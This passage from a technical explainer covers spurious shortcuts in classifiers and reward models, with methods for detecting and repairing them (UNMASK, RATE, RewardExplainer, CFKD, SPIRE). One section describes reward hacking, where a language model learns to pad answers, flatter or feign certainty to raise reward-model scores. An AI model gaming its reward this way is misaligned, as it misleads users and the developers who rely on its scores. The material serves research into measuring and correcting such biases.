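3. They dropped any pattern found in more than 90% of a label's examples, since it might be part of what the label means, and any that predicted its label less than 35% of the time.
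4. They merged patterns that tend to occur together and kept the ten with the best combined score for odds ratio, coverage and precision.

An odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of the label are ten times as high when the pattern is present as when it is absent.

### Testing whether the classifier uses a pattern

Ravuru and Srivastava start with a quick screen, using examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label associated with it, such as sentence pairs with many shared words and no entailment. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these examples than when the pattern is absent, the pattern goes on to the next test. All ten MNLI patterns passed for both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, which are widely used language models that the researchers had trained on the task.

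GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The rule checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o revises it using feedback, up to a fixed number of attempts. For the accepted edits, Ravuru and Srivastava measure how the probability of the label associated with the pattern changes between each original and its edit. (The formula in the paper misprints this difference with the edited text in both terms, which would always give zero.) They count a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

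The table shows all ten patterns. Coverage is the share of the label's examples that contain the pattern. The shifts appear to be BERT's, since the paper reports smaller shifts for RoBERTa on the three patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage, % | Edited pairs | Paired shift, points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
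| Over 50% of words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
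| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

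BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Ravuru and Srivastava report that neither model used the pattern with the highest odds ratio, and conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a classifier exploits it. The general point is right, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Its average shift of −7.4 points is close to the −7.9 for negation, which counted as used, but it was tested on only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation. By the paper's estimate, a test with so few pairs had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so it would be fairer to say that use of the pattern was not confirmed.

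### Sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two collections of film reviews, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The statistical filter selected ten patterns in each, such as the presence of "excellent" or "superb". Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough to test on a BERT classifier. The classifier used none of them, with average shifts below one percentage point.

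They regard this as the correct result, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. The test shows that BERT doesn't depend on particular sentiment words, such as "excellent", when the rest of the review still expresses the same opinion. BERT may still respond to "excellent", though. Each edit had to keep the review positive, so GPT-4o could replace the word with other praise, and a classifier that responds equally to both wordings would show no shift.

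These results also serve as a rough control. If GPT-4o's rewriting changed BERT's predictions regardless of what it removed, the predictions for film reviews should have changed too.

### Patterns removed together

Texts often contain several patterns. By default, GPT-4o tries to remove all of them at once, and the whole shift is attributed to each pattern that disappears. In one example from the paper, a single rewrite removed four patterns from a pair of sentences about temples in Nepal.

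Suppose a classifier gives the comment "you are an idiot" a 0.90 probability of being toxic. Rewriting only the insult lowers the probability to 0.30, rewriting only "you" lowers it to 0.88, and rewriting both lowers it to 0.28. If we rewrite both together and attribute the whole change to each, each gets a shift of −0.62. That is close to the insult's separate effect of −0.60, but 31 times the −0.02 effect of "you".

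On CivilComments, a collection of online comments where the task is to detect toxicity, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including mentions of race or religion, frequent use of "you", and insults such as "idiot". Removing them together lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 points. For a stricter test, Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time and kept the others. For BERT, the interjection pattern no longer passed, but the other nine did. They didn't run this test on MNLI, so the nine patterns BERT used there may amount to fewer separate shortcuts. Three of them measure word overlap in different ways.

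Ravuru and Srivastava call the joint shift an upper bound on each pattern's own contribution. That holds if all the patterns push the prediction in the same direction. If one raises the prediction and another lowers it, removing both can make each look less important than it is. But joint removal can reveal two patterns that each suffice for a prediction.

### Mistakes in the edits

One reviewer audited 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, and found that 94 kept the original label and 98 properly removed the pattern.

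Five of the six label errors were in MNLI, where GPT-4o had narrowed or softened the meaning, such as by changing "never" to "rarely". Such changes tend to turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. A sound classifier should then lower its probability of contradiction, but the test counts that drop as evidence of a shortcut. If 10% of the edits change the label, they can account for at most 10 points of the average shift. Four of the nine patterns that BERT used have shifts of less than 10 points. The true contribution is probably much smaller, since the reviewer considered all five cases borderline, but it would be worth recomputing the shifts without the edits that changed the label. On CivilComments, where one edit in 50 failed, the same bound is 2 points, negligible next to shifts of 24 or more.

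An edit can also satisfy a rule without removing the feature. In the example about Nepal, the original hypothesis claims that "neither" Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows how to build it. GPT-4o rewrote this to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The rule for negation lists "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot", so it returned false even though the edited sentence still contains a negation. A mistake like this makes the measured shift too small.

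Executable rules also limit the search. A rule can count words or compare lengths, but it can't detect an ironic tone or a topic, so UNMASK will not find a classifier's dependence on either.

### Using the rules to repair a classifier

The rules can sort training examples into groups by label and by whether a pattern is present, so people don't have to label the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava took equal numbers from each group and compared several repairs. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only a network's last layer on the balanced data. Product of experts trains a small model on the patterns alone and combines it with the main model during training, which makes the main model less likely to learn them.

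They scored the CivilComments classifiers by worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, formed from two labels and eight identities such as "Muslim" or "female". For MNLI, they used HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading. A typical HANS problem is whether "The judge thanked the lawyer" implies "The lawyer thanked the judge". These are the results for BERT, in per cent:

| Repair | Part retrained | CivilComments, worst group | HANS accuracy |
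|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.97 | 52.41 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Last layer | 71.84 | No gain |
| Fine-tuning on the balanced groups | Whole network | 67.03 | 56.84 |
| Product of experts | Whole network | 65.96 | 63.84 |
| Product of experts, with group weights | Whole network | 64.66 | 64.99 |

The best method on one task was among the worst on the other. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that this is because the tasks have different kinds of shortcuts. In CivilComments, the identity terms mostly push predictions towards "toxic", and the network's internal features already separate toxic comments from harmless ones fairly well. Retraining the last layer gives those features more weight. In MNLI, the shortcuts are spread over three labels and involve how two sentences relate. The last layer can only reweight what the rest of the network computes, so retraining it won't help if the network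 barely represents who thanked whom. Consistent with this explanation, the unrepaired BERT was right on only 9.5% of the HANS problems where the hypothesis reused the premise's words but didn't follow from it.

On CivilComments, the automatic groups worked about as well as the hand-labelled groups in an earlier study, which reached 70.1%. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 92.6% to 91.0%. Simpler ways of finding patterns did worse with the same repair. A list of the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity gave 64.8%, and GPT-4o's proposals without the statistical filter gave 65.1%.

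The ranking changed with product of experts, where the word list gave 69.3% and UNMASK 66.0%. The word list consisted entirely of insults. For all eight identities, UNMASK's classifier was more accurate on harmless comments than those from the simpler methods, and less accurate on toxic comments. A developer has to decide whether it is worse to flag harmless comments or to miss toxic ones, because worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors.

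It is less clear whether testing the classifier improved the repair. Dropping the interjections, which had failed the single-pattern test, raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.67% to 71.84%, but results varied by more than that between training runs. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the edited texts out of training to test the repaired models on them. The average shifts in BERT were 52% to 62% smaller after four of the repairs, so a good part of the reliance remained.

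### Why reward models need this kind of test

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, then train a language model to write responses that score highly. A spurious feature does more damage in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier because the language model learns to produce that feature. For example, if a reward model gives higher scores to padded answers, the language model learns to pad its answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

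Only differences between scores have a meaning. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response $R_1$ is better than $R_2$ is

$$P(R_1 \succ R_2) = \sigma\bigl(r(R_1) - r(R_2)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. If two responses are otherwise equal and a bulleted list adds 1 to the score, the model gives the response with the list a 73% chance of being better.

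Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a set of human preferences for evaluating reward models. In the safety section, when a prompt asked for personal information, a refusal phrase was strongly associated with the preferred response (odds ratio 161). In the maths section, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. They didn't test a reward model, so these are patterns in the data that a reward model might use. Some may not be spurious, since refusing to reveal personal information could be the correct response. They say the pipeline recovers known biases of reward models. But in the section on staying focused, most responses of more than 300 words were rejected, so a reward model with the known preference for long answers would do badly there.

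### RATE: rewriting twice

Comparing average scores for responses with and without a feature is an unreliable way to measure the feature's effect, because the responses may differ in other ways. Long responses, for example, may also contain more information. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses GPT-4o to rewrite each response, with the aim of adding or removing only that feature. But GPT-4o tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos, and a reward model may well give the corrected version a higher score regardless of the feature.

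Their solution is to rewrite every response twice. The first rewrite changes the feature, the second changes it back, and the comparison is between the two rewrites. Write $w = 1$ if response $y$ has the feature and $w = 0$ if it doesn't, and $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite that sets the feature to $w$. The estimated effect for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\[4pt] r(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - r(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

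In both cases, this is the score with the feature minus the score without it. The second rewrite serves as a sham edit because it has the feature's original value but has been through the same rewriter.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The feature they chose was whether the review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter, and they added typos only to reviews that start with one. The table shows two of their examples. "One rewrite" compares the original with the first rewrite, and "two rewrites" compares the first rewrite with the second.

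| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect, one rewrite | Effect, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0.0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

With one rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 1.0 on average, but that figure comes entirely from the typos. With two rewrites, neither of the texts being compared has the typos, and the effect almost vanishes. GPT-4o also changed "my girlfriend" to "an ex-girlfriend" in the second review to make it start with a vowel. The second rewrite reads "my ex-girlfriend", so that change cancels too.

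Across the full set of reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the other estimates became increasingly negative. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

### When two rewrites don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE correctly estimates the average effect under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This assumption fails if a language model adds a useful example whenever it lengthens an answer and deletes one whenever it shortens an answer. Only the long version then has the example, so RATE attributes the example's value to length.

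The other assumption is that the side effects add a fixed amount to the score, whatever the feature's value. If a reward model penalised typos heavily in formal answers and hardly at all in casual ones, an estimate from typo-free rewrites wouldn't show how it treats formality in text with typos.

Reporting the effects for $w = 1$ and $w = 0$ separately is also useful, because Reber and colleagues found that they can differ substantially. Similarly, adding a coloured patch to a skin image had a different effect from removing one.

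For several leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Developers had designed one of the models to correct biases in an earlier one, but it had improved less on length than the plain comparison suggested.

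Some features can be edited without a language model. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses fixed rules to delete headers, bold type and list markers while keeping every other character. These edits make no unintended changes that a second rewrite would need to cancel, but they work only for features that can be deleted mechanically.

### Comparing reward models with people

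A reward model that responds to a feature isn't necessarily wrong, because people may like the feature too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had people judge the same pairs of answers as the reward models. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used double rewriting to create one version of each answer with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

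The four reward models in the study were all trained on the same preference data. They scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. These results are consistent with the small effects of length that RATE found. A model can score padded answers higher in most pairs but only by a small margin, and people here mostly disliked the padding.

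For lists, by contrast, the reward models mostly agreed with people. They scored the structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% of these pairs. Without the human judgements, a developer might have mistaken this preference for the models' worst bias and tried to correct it.

Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. The reward models favoured flattering answers no more often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority of human judges on 40.6% of the pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes, since the judges often disagreed among themselves.

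Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the labellers chose that response 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have learned from even this weak correlation. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

Some rewrite instructions changed more than one thing. For vagueness, GPT-4o was told to cover a wider range of topics in one direction and go deeper into a single topic in the other. These changes depend on the direction, so double rewriting can't cancel them. But people judged the same pairs, so the comparison between people and models is still fair.

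### A repair that can overshoot

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, in which the original preferred response was still the better one. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

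| Feature | Change in how often models favour it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

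Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the fall is clear only for vagueness and jargon, and disagreement may have increased for lists and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because before the repair the models had favoured these features no more than people did.

The training pairs are likely to cause overshooting because the feature always appears in the worse response, so the model learns to penalise it rather than ignore it. If people don't mind the feature, adding it equally often to preferred and rejected responses would probably be safer.

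As with RoentMod's X-rays, the same program, here GPT-4o, produced both the training and test pairs. Human-written answers would make a stronger test.

### Searching for what a reward model rewards

All these tests start from a list of suspected features. In *RewardExplainer* (September 2026), He, Wu and colleagues automate the search for features without such a list. They train a language model to compare two responses and describe behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one higher. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. They then train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

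This test compares each original with a single rewrite, so the rewriter's side effects don't cancel. Requiring that adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score offers some protection. Suppose a behaviour is worth 0.2 points and the rewriter's general polish adds 0.3 to every rewrite. Adding the behaviour raises the score by 0.5, but removing it also raises the score, by 0.1, so the explanation fails. The test will miss some weak effects, but general polish alone can't make an explanation pass.

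On one reward model, 48.4% of the best explainer's explanations passed, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without special training and 21.1% for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Even with training, the best explainer failed more than half the time, so it is risky to trust a language model's explanation of why a response scored well without checking it.

From 50 pairs of responses, He and colleagues identified six suspicious behaviours that another reward model appeared to favour:

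- padding
- formal or polished wording
- restating the user's own details
- mentioning related matters nobody asked about
- assertive phrasing
- precise statements of uncertainty

A language model helped decide which behaviours were unrelated to quality. That judgement is debatable for the last behaviour, because an honest margin of error improves many answers. Training a reward model against all statements of uncertainty could make it favour overconfidence.

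To repair the reward models, He and colleagues added these behaviours to rejected responses, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. They also fine-tuned each model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data to measure how much of the gain came from extra training alone. The scores are percentages on two tests of resistance to superficial features.

| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
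|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data produced most of the improvement for the first two models. Skywork, which started strongest, gained about one point or less on either test. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not compare targeted data with ordinary data, so some of their improvement may also have come from further training.

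### Other work from 2026

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found that scores depended on the order of the answers and on styles typical of particular language models. Their linear correction, applied after training, works for the simpler biases but fails for others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also avoids retraining. It finds neurons whose activity varies with a known spurious feature, then tries to cancel their effect on the comparison between two responses.

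Methods that train on edited responses need a rule for handling failed edits. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects an edit if it shares too few words with the original, with stricter limits for maths and code, where a small change can make a correct answer wrong. If no valid edit remains, the training example keeps its full weight. This avoids penalising an example for an untested shortcut, but it also leaves shortcuts that are hard to edit in the training data.

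Reducing one bias in a reward model can also redirect the pressure of training to another, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues. A language model that can no longer raise its score by writing more may do so by sounding more certain. After repairing a reward model for length, a developer should therefore repeat the edits for the other features, using responses from a language model trained against the repaired version.

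## Retraining on counterfactuals

The counterfactuals that expose a shortcut can also help remove it. A false counterfactual changes the model's prediction without changing the task feature, so it is by definition an input that the model gets wrong. If developers add enough of these to the training data with correct labels, the model can no longer fit the data by relying on the spurious feature alone.

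### The labelling rule

A false counterfactual keeps its original label, and a true counterfactual gets the new one. If the watermark fades and the person is still smiling, the label stays "smiling". If the smile disappears, the label becomes "not smiling".

For example, a dataset might contain 500 smiling faces, 98% with a bold watermark, and 500 non-smiling faces, 98% with a faint one. The four groups then contain 490, 10, 10 and 490 faces. An explainer generates counterfactuals for the two large groups, half of them from each, and a developer adds them to the data. The columns group the images by label and watermark.

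| Images added | Smiling, bold | Smiling, faint | Not smiling, bold | Not smiling, faint | Smiling among bold, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 | 98.0 |
| 490 false counterfactuals, original labels | 490 | 255 | 255 | 490 | 65.8 |
| 980 false counterfactuals, original labels | 490 | 500 | 500 | 490 | 49.5 |
| 980 false counterfactuals, new labels | 980 | 10 | 10 | 980 | 99.0 |
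| 980 true counterfactuals that also change the watermark, new labels | 980 | 10 | 10 | 980 | 99.0 |

Adding 980 false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels makes the watermark almost useless for predicting whether a face is smiling. Using the new labels instead strengthens the correlation, because each image then pairs a bold watermark with "smiling" or a faint one with "not smiling".

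The counterfactuals in the last row have correct labels, but they only move faces from one large group to the other. Bender and colleagues mention that some explainers fail this way. A true counterfactual that changed only the smile would even out the groups as well as a false one. But the model already classifies it correctly, so training on it corrects less.

A model learns little from counterfactuals that barely flip its prediction. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* therefore continued the search for each counterfactual until the classifier gave the new class a confidence of 0.8. Searching further makes a false counterfactual more informative, but the image may lose its connection with the original.

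### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) applies the labelling rule in a loop. Knowledge distillation normally means training one model to imitate another. Here the classifier learns from a teacher's judgements of its counterfactuals. In the 2025 version, Bender and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. For each training image, choose a different class and generate a counterfactual for it, using SCE.
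2. Show the teacher the original and the counterfactual. The teacher decides whether the task feature has changed.
3. Add each false counterfactual to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.
5. Generate counterfactuals for the validation images and record what share of them the teacher accepts as true.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the classifier from the round with the highest share.

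The paper is inconsistent about step 3. In its text, true counterfactuals are also added to the training data, with the new label, but its pseudocode adds only the false ones. The 2023 version added both. The 2025 descriptions of the teachers match the pseudocode, since a teacher either adds a counterfactual or discards it. The published results therefore probably come from the version that adds only false ones.

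The loop is self-limiting. Once the classifier stops relying on the watermark, changing the watermark no longer flips its predictions, so the explainer produces fewer false counterfactuals. The reward model repairs by Bharadwaj and colleagues were not self-limiting, because they added a fixed number of edited responses whether or not the model still favoured the feature.

The share in step 5 is called feedback accuracy. If the teacher accepts 8 of 100 counterfactuals before the repair and 85 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 8% to 85%. Ordinary validation accuracy can't guide the choice of round, because a model can score higher on it by using the shortcut. The 2023 paper shows this with a blond-hair classifier trained on faces whose brightness was perfectly correlated with hair colour. As CFKD repaired the classifier, feedback accuracy and accuracy on test data without the correlation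 both rose, while validation accuracy fell.

Feedback accuracy still depends on the explainer. If the explainer can't change the background, a classifier that relies on the background could score well, because the teacher would see only counterfactuals that change something else. A counterfactual that changes both the task feature and the spurious one also counts as accepted.

### The teachers

Most of the experiments use an oracle teacher, a second network trained on a larger dataset without the spurious correlation. The oracle labels each counterfactual. If its label differs from that of the classifier under repair, the counterfactual counts as false and is added to the training data. Using an oracle makes large experiments reproducible, but the 2023 paper acknowledges that it is unsuitable in practice, because anyone with such a dataset should train on it directly.

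Another automatic teacher uses a mask showing where the task feature is in the image. It adds up the pixel changes inside the mask, subtracts those outside it, and accepts the counterfactual if the result is positive. Somebody has to draw the masks, and this method can't distinguish a spurious feature from the task feature when both occupy the same pixels.

A human teacher sees the two images side by side and decides whether to add the counterfactual or discard it. The teacher has to recognise the task feature but doesn't have to identify the spurious one, which can be hard to see if it is something like a brightness shift. The 2023 paper reports that in some of its examples it isn't obvious what the explainer changed, although the repair worked.

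In that paper, each round used 500 counterfactuals, and most repairs took up to five rounds. At ten seconds per pair, a person would need about seven hours to judge the 2,500 pairs in five rounds. The researchers also tried grouping the counterfactuals by the kind of change, so that a person could reject a whole cluster at once. Bender, Kunz and colleagues reduce the work further with DiDAE, an explainer that edits one direction of a dictionary at a time, so the teacher makes one decision per direction.

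The demonstration uses a classifier that separates photographs of freight cars from those of passenger cars. DiDAE took 6,144 directions from a public dictionary and ranked them by how many edits along each one flipped the classifier's predictions. One high-ranking direction, with 40 confirmed flips, corresponded to a central view down a receding railway track. After a single round of CFKD on that direction, average accuracy over the groups rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. The track-view shortcut had not been reported before. DiDAE also found graffiti, which an earlier study had already linked to freight cars.

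*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) adapts CFKD to data in which some classes are rare. In this version, the teacher supplies the correct label for every counterfactual instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The method is meant for domain experts, but the experiments also rely on oracles.

The evidence for human teachers is thin. In the 2025 paper, a person judged only the synthetic Square images, at a correlation of 0.6. The human, mask and oracle teachers all improved the classifier, the oracle most. In the 2023 paper, human teachers did about as well as the oracle on the faces with altered brightness. A person also taught a follicle classifier with three rounds of 100 counterfactuals. Afterwards, the explainer correctly tried to remove the layers of cells around the egg instead of changing the follicle's size. But the researchers could not measure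 the improvement because they had no follicle data without the correlation. Neither paper measures how well a human teacher repairs a shortcut that arose naturally.

### Results on five datasets

Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with five other repairs. For every dataset except the follicles, they used 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96, which corresponds to the split of 490, 10, 10 and 490. The table gives average group accuracy in per cent.

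| Data | No repair | DiffAug | GroupDRO | Deep Feature Reweighting | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
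| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find a direction inside the network that represents the spurious feature and make the classifier less sensitive to it. DiffAug is a useful control because it adds variations of the training images, generated with the same diffusion model that CFKD's explainer uses, regardless of what the classifier relies on. It made no difference on three of the datasets, so adding generated images is not enough by itself.

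CFKD did best on every dataset except Camelyon17, where RR-ClArC was 2.6 points ahead. Bender and colleagues say CFKD was at a disadvantage because they gave the other repairs perfect group labels. But CFKD's oracle was also a considerable advantage, because it had learned the task from data without the correlation, which none of the other repairs could use. Delzer and Bender also found CFKD the most consistently effective repair in their comparison, though Bender is CFKD's first author.

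CFKD's advantage is clearest when the correlation is perfect and the small groups are empty. Deep Feature Reweighting and RR-ClArC can't be applied then because they need examples from those groups, while CFKD can generate the missing combinations. CFKD also improved classifiers trained on data without the planted correlation. Bender and colleagues infer that it must have corrected other, unknown spurious features. Another possible reason is that the oracle had access to more data, so its feedback gave the classifiers extra information about the task.

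The gains were smaller with a strong pre-trained model. When Bender and colleagues applied CFKD to their Camelyon17 classifiers built on UNI, average group accuracy rose 2.7 points to 70.6% with fine-tuning and 4.6 points to 75.2% without it. The network trained from scratch gained 23.4 points and reached a higher accuracy than either.

### Changing the explainer or the teacher

The repair can only be as good as the counterfactuals. Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three older explainers and left the rest of CFKD as it was. These are the average group accuracies after the repair, in per cent:

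| Data | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, copyright tag | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

ACE worked as well as SCE for the copyright tag, which is small and in a corner. But CFKD with ACE did not change the accuracy of the Square and Camelyon17 classifiers, which fits ACE's difficulty with features that cover the whole image. DiME and FastDiME made the Camelyon17 classifier worse than it was without repair.

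FastDiME's 88.1% on Square is surprising because, in the earlier test of explainers, it flipped only 24% of the predictions on that dataset, and its changes were seldom mainly to the background. Perhaps a few good false counterfactuals per round are enough when the images are this simple. In any case, an explainer's scores on other measures don't reliably predict how useful it will be for repairing a model.

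Bender and colleagues also tried a teacher that accepts or rejects counterfactuals at random, on Square images with a correlation of 0.6. After one round, the classifier was no better than guessing. A random teacher calls many true counterfactuals false, so a square that has changed from dark to bright keeps the label for dark, and the classifier learns that the task feature is unreliable. Careless judgements can therefore make the model worse than it was before retraining.

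### SPIRE: choosing how many edits to add

CFKD adds whatever false counterfactuals the explainer finds. SPIRE, from *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021), instead calculates how many edited images each group needs. It works with objects in photographs and requires an outline of each object, which the COCO dataset of everyday scenes provides.

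To find spurious objects, SPIRE covers one of two objects in a photograph with a grey box and checks whether the model still detects the other. When Plumb and colleagues covered the people in pictures of tennis rackets, the prediction for "tennis rackets" changed 63% of the time. Placing a grey box of the same size elsewhere in the picture would have helped show whether the box itself affected the prediction. However, unedited photographs also suggest that the model relied on people, since it detected 86.6% of the rackets when people were present and 41.2% when they were not.

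Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects in this way and found 29 in which covering one object changed at least 40% of the predictions for the other. The list would have been hard to guess from the data. For example, the model relied on the presence of people to detect toothbrushes, although people are no more common in pictures with a toothbrush than in other pictures. It was also less likely to detect a tie when a cat was present. Conversely, when the researchers created strong correlations between the objects in 13 pairs, five of the pairs led to little or no loss of accuracy on balanced data.

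The repair aims for data in which the spurious object is equally common with and without the main one. Suppose half the images contain a racket, half contain a person, and a share $p$ of the images with a person contain a racket. If $p$ is above 0.5, SPIRE makes each of four kinds of edit to a share $(2p-1)/2p$ of the images it applies to. With 200 images and $p = 0.9$, the share is $0.8/1.8$, or 40 of the 90 images in each large group:

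| Group | Original images | Object covered | Object pasted in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | | | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 (person covered) | 40 (racket pasted in) | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 (racket covered) | 40 (person pasted in) | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | | | 90 |

The presence of a person now doesn't predict whether an image contains a racket, and neither do the traces of editing. Half of the 80 images with a grey box contain a racket, as do half of the 80 with a pasted object. Plumb and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, QCEC, which covers one of the two objects at random in every image. Under QCEC, the four groups would contain 90, 55, 55 and 110 images, so 62% of the images with a person would still contain a racket, compared with 33% of those without.

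In most real collections, any particular object is rare, and making the groups equal would require far too many edits. SPIRE then settles for making the two objects independent. When they occur together more often than chance would predict, it covers the person in $\delta$ images that contain both, and the racket in another $\delta$. The formula for $\delta$ simplifies to

$$N_{\text{both}} \times N_{\text{neither}} = (N_{\text{racket only}} + \delta)(N_{\text{person only}} + \delta)$$

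In a set of 840 photographs, for example, 100 might contain both a person and a racket, 20 only a racket, 320 only a person and 400 neither. Then $\delta$ is 80, because $100 \times 400 = (20 + 80)(320 + 80)$. Before the edits, 24% of the photographs with a person contain a racket, compared with 5% of those without. After the edits, the figure is 20% for both groups.

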